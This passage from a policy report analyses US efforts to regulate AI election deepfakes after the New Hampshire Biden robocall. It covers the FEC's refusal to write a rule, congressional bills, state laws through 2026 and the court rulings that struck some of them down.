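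A less well-known case from 1993 is closer to the disputed situation. A satirical mailer from the National Republican Congressional Committee falsely attributed statements to a candidate but carried a disclaimer naming its real source. The FEC found no fraud of the kind part (a) requires. The outcome favours Cooksey, although Public Citizen's proposed rule would also have exempted obvious satire.

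The cases tend to support Cooksey's reading, because the FEC has consistently asked whether voters were misled about the source of a message. But as he describes them, none involved a realistic recording of a candidate's own voice or image, so the FEC could have treated deepfakes differently.

### Cooksey's other reasons and the replies

Besides citing past cases, Cooksey pointed out that several bills in Congress would ban deceptive AI content in campaigns or direct the FEC to regulate it. He took this as evidence that the FEC did not yet have the power to regulate it. The inference is weak because two of the bills he named would have applied to "any person", whereas Public Citizen wanted a rule only for candidates and their agents. Congress might well need to pass a law to reach outside groups even if part (a) already covered a candidate's deepfakes.

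Cooksey also argued that the FEC lacked the technical expertise to write such a rule and was not ready to draw a line between unlawful deepfakes and parody. Public Citizen called its request simple, but that line is hard to draw with or without a rule. Under the case-by-case approach Cooksey preferred, commissioners would have to draw it when deciding the first complaint about a deepfake, with no rule to guide them or the campaign.

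Cooksey's strongest practical argument was that there was little to regulate. The FEC had received no enforcement cases or requests for advice involving AI, federal campaigns had made little use of it, and the concerns remained "for the most part, theoretical". Weissman had already answered this in August, in Public Citizen's *FEC Should Reverse Dangerous Decision To Not Regulate Deepfakes*, calling it "preposterous" to wait for fraud to happen and then study the consequences. Whether to wait was a policy judgment, though, and Cooksey could fairly say that an agency needs some record of a problem before it can design a rule.

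Cooksey used the evidence selectively. To show that people could still spot deepfakes, he quoted Public Citizen's petition, which had conceded the point, but not the October comment that largely withdrew the concession, even though he cited that comment for another purpose in the same paragraph. To show that such fakery is not new, he also cited a doctored photograph from 1950, which Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff had circulated to make Senator Millard Tydings appear to be talking to a Communist leader. But people quickly recognised the photograph as a fake and Tydings still lost his seat, so the example gives little support to the idea that exposing a fake undoes the damage.

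The statement does not discuss the New Hampshire robocall. Cooksey referred only to "a few widely publicized instances" that Public Citizen had raised in its petition, which it filed six months before the calls. He must have known about the calls, since he cites the comment in which the Institute for Free Speech used the robocall against the petition. Leaving it out was defensible, because part (a) could not apply to Kramer on the known facts. But the robocall was an actual use of AI to deceive thousands of voters in a federal election, which is hard to reconcile with his description of the danger as mostly theoretical.

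Cooksey argued that a rule against deceptive AI ads would restrict political speech because of its content. He said a court would therefore apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and would probably strike the rule down because less restrictive options, such as disclosure, were available. But Public Citizen's rule already exempted deepfakes with a clear notice, so a campaign could have complied by adding one. In its comment to the FCC, the group noted that the Supreme Court had upheld required sponsor disclaimers on political television ads in *Citizens United* (2010). That precedent helps the group's case, although requiring a speaker to say that an ad's own content is fake is more demanding than requiring them to name who paid for it.

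Cooksey's position in September was also in tension with his June letter to the FCC. He had warned the FCC to stay out of a field that he said belonged exclusively to the FEC, but now argued that the FEC had no authority to do what Public Citizen wanted. The two claims are compatible, since the FEC could have sole authority over disclaimers and none over deceptive content, but in practice they left neither commission with a new rule.

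### The commission and Congress after the vote

The FEC had promised to judge deepfakes case by case, but by May 2025 departures had left it with three commissioners, one fewer than it needs to open an investigation or adopt a rule. While it lacked a fourth member, it could not act on the complaints that Weissman had promised Public Citizen would file.

Only Congress could have given the Federal Election Commission (FEC) wider authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) listed twelve bills introduced in the 2023–24 Congress. One of them, S. 3875, would have required disclaimers on certain political ads made with AI. The Senate Rules Committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in May 2024. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would have had the FEC set criteria for identifying AI-generated content and write the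 disclaimers. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content to influence an election.

The bill that most closely fit the robocall was the Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act, which would, under certain conditions, have barred anyone from distributing deceptive AI audio that impersonated a candidate. Its sponsors had introduced it in 2023, before Kramer made his calls.

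In September 2024 Representatives Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, proposed another bill, which Schiff described as "probably the lowest hanging fruit there is". But they acknowledged that it was a long shot and hoped to attach it to legislation that Congress had to pass, according to Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes*. All of these bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

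## State election deepfake laws from the 2024 wave to the 2026 midterms

While the bills in Congress did not pass, 15 states passed their first lasting election deepfake laws in 2024, and 12 more did so over the next two years. These figures come from the entries in Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated on 9 November 2026. They exclude Massachusetts, which passed a temporary law in November 2024 that expired three months later.

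| First law | States | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas, Washington | 5 |
| 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin | 20 |
| 2025 | Kentucky, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Dakota | 27 |
| 2026 | Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee, Vermont | 32 |

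The R Street Institute, a think tank, also counted 20 states with such laws as of November 2024 and 15 new laws that year. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 states in June 2026, one fewer than the tracker. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) reports that NCSL's 31 included California and Hawaii, whose laws courts had struck down, leaving 29 states with laws in effect.

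The court rulings don't explain the difference, since the tracker's 32 also include those two states. The difference may be Pennsylvania, because WashU Law's *Political Media*, another table of state statutes, omits it. It could also be Louisiana, which passed its law in the same month as NCSL's count.

Public Citizen's announcements don't always match its tracker. In May 2025, *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* called Montana the 25th state. Montana is 24th in the tracker, or 25th if the expired Massachusetts law is counted.

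### What the laws require

A typical election deepfake law bans distributing a deepfake close to an election unless it carries a prescribed label. Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026) reports NCSL's count that 28 of the 31 states had disclosure laws. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label.

Texas restricts election deepfakes for 30 days before an election and New Hampshire for 90, while Maryland's ban applies all year. Many state laws exempt news organisations, online platforms and recognisable satire, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Some require proof that the distributor intended to deceive, and others apply to anyone who should have known the content was fake.

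Penalties range from a $1,000 fine per violation in Wisconsin to up to five years in prison in Maryland. In Roll Call's *States move to label deepfake political ads*, Megan Bellamy of the Voting Rights Lab, which tracks election laws, said a campaign might decide that a deepfake was worth a $1,000 fine if it went viral. She added that Wisconsin's law covers only campaign-affiliated groups.

Several of these laws would not have covered the New Hampshire robocall. Texas's 2019 statute covers only video. Louisiana's law on campaign ads excludes candidates for federal office, so a fake of a congressional candidate needs no warning under that law. But in May 2026 Louisiana passed a separate law on campaign calls that use an artificial version of a public figure's voice. The caller must disclose the artificial voice at the start of the call or face a fine of up to $2,500 for a first violation.

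### New Hampshire's and Minnesota's laws applied to the call

New Hampshire responded to the robocall with a disclosure law, HB 1596. The New Hampshire General Court's *Requiring a disclosure of deceptive artificial intelligence usage in political advertising* (2024) bars anyone from distributing, within 90 days of an election, an AI-generated message that they know or should know is a deepfake of "a candidate, election official, or party on the state or local ballot". The ban does not apply if the message carries a statement that AI manipulated or generated it and that it depicts speech or conduct that did not occur. In an audio message, a speaker must read the statement at the beginning and end, and also every two minutes if the recording is longer than that.

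Kramer sent his call two days before the primary without such a statement, and he knew the voice was fake, but he might still have escaped this law. Biden's name was not on the ballot, so the law did not protect him if "on the state or local ballot" applies to candidates. If those words apply only to parties, Biden still had to be a "candidate", which Kramer's lawyers disputed at his trial. Legislators knew about the robocall when they amended the bill in March, May and June 2024, but the final text still left room for this defence.

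The act's remedies would also have done little. Only a depicted candidate or election official may sue, so neither Kathleen Sullivan, whose phone number Kramer had used, nor the voters who received the call could have sued under it. The act sets no fine or prison term of its own. Biden could have sought damages, but an injunction would have come too late to stop calls that went out in about an hour. In July 2024, New Hampshire also enacted HB 1432, which added the fraudulent use of deepfakes to its criminal code as a separate offence, according to AGORA's *New Hampshire HB 1432 (Deepfakes)*.

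Minnesota's law fits the call better. The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* makes it a crime to distribute a deepfake without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, if the distributor knows it is a deepfake or recklessly disregards the possibility. The ban applies once absentee voting begins for a presidential primary, and for 90 days before a party's nominating convention.

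The Minnesota law defines a candidate as someone who seeks nomination or election, without mentioning the ballot, and the person depicted need not be a candidate. The main dispute would probably have been over intent, but a jury could infer from the message itself that Kramer meant to influence the result, whatever he said about his motive. A first offence carries at most 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, which is far smaller than the FCC's $6 million fine against him.

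Neither law would have applied if Kramer had hired an impressionist. New Hampshire exempts impersonation that doesn't rely on AI, and Minnesota's definition requires a deepfake to depend substantially on technical means. David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that AI was "only a tool" in the scheme and that a live impersonator "could have accomplished the same thing" (Scanlan, 2024, *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State*). He was more concerned about how easily the suspect had made the message, and he favoured disclosure on AI-generated messages aimed at voters.

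### The robocall as a cause of the 2024 laws

Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* calls the robocall "a catalyst" for legislation in many states. The day after the calls, Weissman had counted more than two dozen states with a law or a bill. Idaho, Indiana, New Mexico, Oregon, Utah and Wisconsin enacted their first laws in March 2024, and by April at least 39 states were considering measures, according to Roll Call. This timing fits the claim, but most legislatures begin their sessions in January, so the number of bills would have risen over those months anyway.

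Minnesota provides more direct evidence. At a committee hearing on 21 February 2024, Representative Zack Stephenson argued for strengthening the state's 2023 law because events in the presidential election had "illustrated pretty dramatically" the need to be aggressive. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *Lawmaker says ‘aggressive’ action needed to combat use of AI, deepfakes* (2024) opens its account of the hearing with the robocall. In May, Minnesota enacted tougher rules that make a convicted candidate for state or local office forfeit the nomination or office. California's legislature cited the robocall in its findings for AB 2839, one of the state's 2024 deepfake laws.

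The law that Minnesota strengthened predated the robocall, however. Five states had acted before 2024, and legislators in seven others had introduced bills in 2023, according to MultiState's *Deepfakes in Electoral Campaigns*. New Hampshire's own bill was also older than the robocall. Its first entry in LegiScan's *NH HB1596* (2024) is its referral to the House election committee on 15 December 2023. The tracker gives no filing date for many of the bills that became law in 2024, so it can't show how many sponsors acted in response to the calls. Wisconsin had a Senate bill by November 2023, and Arizona legislators introduced one in February 2024 that later became part of an enacted law.

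New Hampshire's legislature was also slow to act after the robocall. The House committee split 10–10 on HB 1596 in March, and the full House passed it without debate. In May the House rejected the Senate's version, which sent the bill to a conference committee, and it became law in August. The bill's sponsor, Angela Brennan, said in NHPR's *New Hampshire law requires more transparency in AI-generated political ads* that AI had become a bigger political issue because the tools were more accessible.

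Most states that considered election deepfake bills in 2024 enacted none that year. The tracker shows 23 such states, where bills failed, stalled or were vetoed. South Dakota's Senate passed a bill in February, within weeks of the robocall, but it failed the same month. Louisiana's legislature passed two bills in May, and the governor vetoed both in June. Virginia's legislature passed two in February 2025, and the governor vetoed those too. Louisiana and South Dakota later enacted laws, but Virginia had none by November 2026.

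Seven more states passed their first laws in 2025, a year with no federal general election and long after the robocall had left the headlines. When Public Citizen announced Montana's law, its democracy advocate Ilana Beller said the 2024 surge had come "ahead of the November election". The release did not mention New Hampshire. The approaching election and cheaper AI tools would have produced many of these laws without Kramer's robocall. The call did not start the wave, but it gave legislators a vivid argument and probably helped to produce a stricter law in Minnesota.

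### The laws in court

Election deepfake laws in three states have faced significant court challenges. Christopher Kohls, who made the fake Harris video that Elon Musk shared, challenged the laws in California and Minnesota. The satirical website The Babylon Bee joined the California case and also challenged Hawaii's law.

California's AB 2839 banned certain materially deceptive election content, including digitally made content likely to harm a candidate's prospects, and let any recipient sue. On 29 August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down under the First Amendment in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The judge held that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, so he applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling state interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting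 elections and cited the New Hampshire robocalls as an example of the danger. But he found that the state had not shown why narrower laws, fact-checking or public education would fail.

So the robocall helped California on only one half of the constitutional test. The judge suggested, as one alternative, a law limited to provably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Such a law might have covered Kramer's call, which implied that people who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November. It would not cover a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe, the kind of deepfake Public Citizen warned about in its first petition.

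A second California law, AB 2655, targeted online platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked it on a different ground, finding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the state's Act 191 discriminated by content and speaker and failed strict scrutiny. The ruling came just before the restricted period for the 2026 election began, and two years to the day after Public Citizen had testified for deepfake legislation in Hawaii. The act had no exception for satire. A label would have made a post lawful, but the judge treated the required label as compelled speech and quoted the California court's remark that a mandatory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke".

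Minnesota's law remains in force, but the courts have not found it constitutional. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to suspend it (Colloton, 2026). The court held that Kohls lacked standing because he labeled his videos as parody, so a reasonable viewer would not take them for real and the law did not cover them. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the Harris video without a label, had standing, but she had waited 16 months to seek an injunction and had voted for the 2023 law herself. In March 2026, the challengers asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

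Under that reading, the Minnesota law is less absolute than NCSL's classification suggests. The statute has no exception for labeled videos, but a clear enough label can keep a video from meeting the definition of a deepfake. In a separate case, Musk's company X argued that Section 230 overrode the law. A judge dismissed that claim for lack of standing because X had not shown that it ever distributed deepfakes with the required intent, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

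The tracker marks Hawaii's law "Struck down" but still lists AB 2839 and AB 2655 as "Enacted", without mentioning the rulings. A reader relying on it would overestimate what California can enforce. The tracker also lists two other California laws: AB 2355, which neither judgment concerned, and AB 502, which the state enacted in September 2026.

### Fraud and free speech

Courts in California and Hawaii did not accept that the laws fell within the First Amendment's exception for fraud, which Public Citizen had relied on since 2023. The California judge pointed out that fraud requires someone to rely on the falsehood and suffer an actual injury, while AB 2839 required only that the content be "reasonably likely" to cause harm. Hawaii's law required even less, only reckless disregard of a "risk" of harm.

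The rulings damage Public Citizen's original proposal less than they damage the state laws. The group had asked the FEC for a rule that covered only candidates and their agents, and its model state law exempted obvious satire. Hawaii's law had no such exemption, and California's exempted satire only if it carried a label. New Hampshire exempts satire without requiring a label and lets only the people depicted sue, so its law would be easier to defend. The Hawaii court's reasoning about compelled speech is harder for Public Citizen to answer, because the group relies on labels to make its proposals constitutional. If higher courts adopt that reasoning, states will have to justify even their disclosure laws under strict scrutiny.

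Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argue that states should prohibit harmful conduct whether or not anyone uses AI. They would target lies about how to vote, impersonation of candidates and election officials, fabricated endorsements and hidden sponsors. They cite Kramer's acquittal as a warning. Their approach would close the loophole for human impressionists in the New Hampshire and Minnesota laws. It would still need careful drafting, because the laws New Hampshire used to prosecute Kramer already prohibited conduct regardless of whether AI was used.

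### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 a House committee was about to consider a budget provision that threatened all the state deepfake laws. It would have stopped states from enforcing AI safeguards for ten years. Public Citizen called the provision "dangerous" and said Congress was threatening to undo the states' work after failing to pass protections of its own. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

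Five more states passed their first election deepfake laws in 2026. Congress had not set a national standard by August. That month, Curi and Deehan reported that House Democrats planned to push an election deepfake bill in 2027 if they won control.

### Deepfakes in the 2026 midterms

By early September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI during the election cycle. They accounted for nearly $80 million in spending, and about seven in ten carried no AI disclosure, according to the article carried by the Kansas Press Association. The count includes harmless uses of AI, so it doesn't show how many ads deceived voters or broke a law. But it weakens Cooksey's 2024 claim that federal campaigns had made little use of AI.

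Some of the deepfakes closely resembled the ones Public Citizen had warned about. Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, had posted a video on his own account in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, said she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Her lawyers demanded that he stop posting such videos, and he replied with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist". The FEC had declined to settle how to treat federal candidates who fake a rival's words.

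In Texas, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint in September against the incumbent, Dan Patrick. His campaign had run AI-generated ads showing her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Texas bans such ads for 30 days before an election, and Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. The ban would not have begun until October if counted back from election day, 3 November. Patrick's campaign removed the ads but called them "obvious parody".

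Other targets had no deepfake law to invoke. In North Carolina, a candidate for the state senate could only send her opponent a warning letter. In Massachusetts, a Republican running for governor used a clone of incumbent Maura Healey's voice in an Instagram ad. The state House had passed two deepfake bills in February, but they died in the Senate, and in November the Senate removed deepfake provisions from another bill.

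Tech Policy Press called the earlier laws "largely symbolic" and said there had apparently been no prosecutions in the elections just past. Walker's examples from 2026 include no convictions, only demand letters and a complaint. The laws may still have led some campaigns to avoid deepfakes or label them, which a count of prosecutions would not show.

Labels have limits even when campaigns use them. The Kansas Press Association article describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans, in which people who saw warning labels on misleading AI-generated images were less likely to believe the posts. But labels that only identified an image as AI-generated did little to change people's willingness to share or otherwise engage with it. Another study found that an AI label also made people rate headlines as less accurate. Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont legislators on behalf of NCSL that the research was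 unclear on whether disclosure labels work, that the effects were small and that a label might hurt the campaign using it.

Public Citizen argued that labels remove the deception, and the experiments partly support this, since labels reduced belief. But labels may not prevent damage to the person depicted. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that deepfake ads can be effective even when viewers know they are fake, and most states with these laws allow a labeled deepfake to run until election day.
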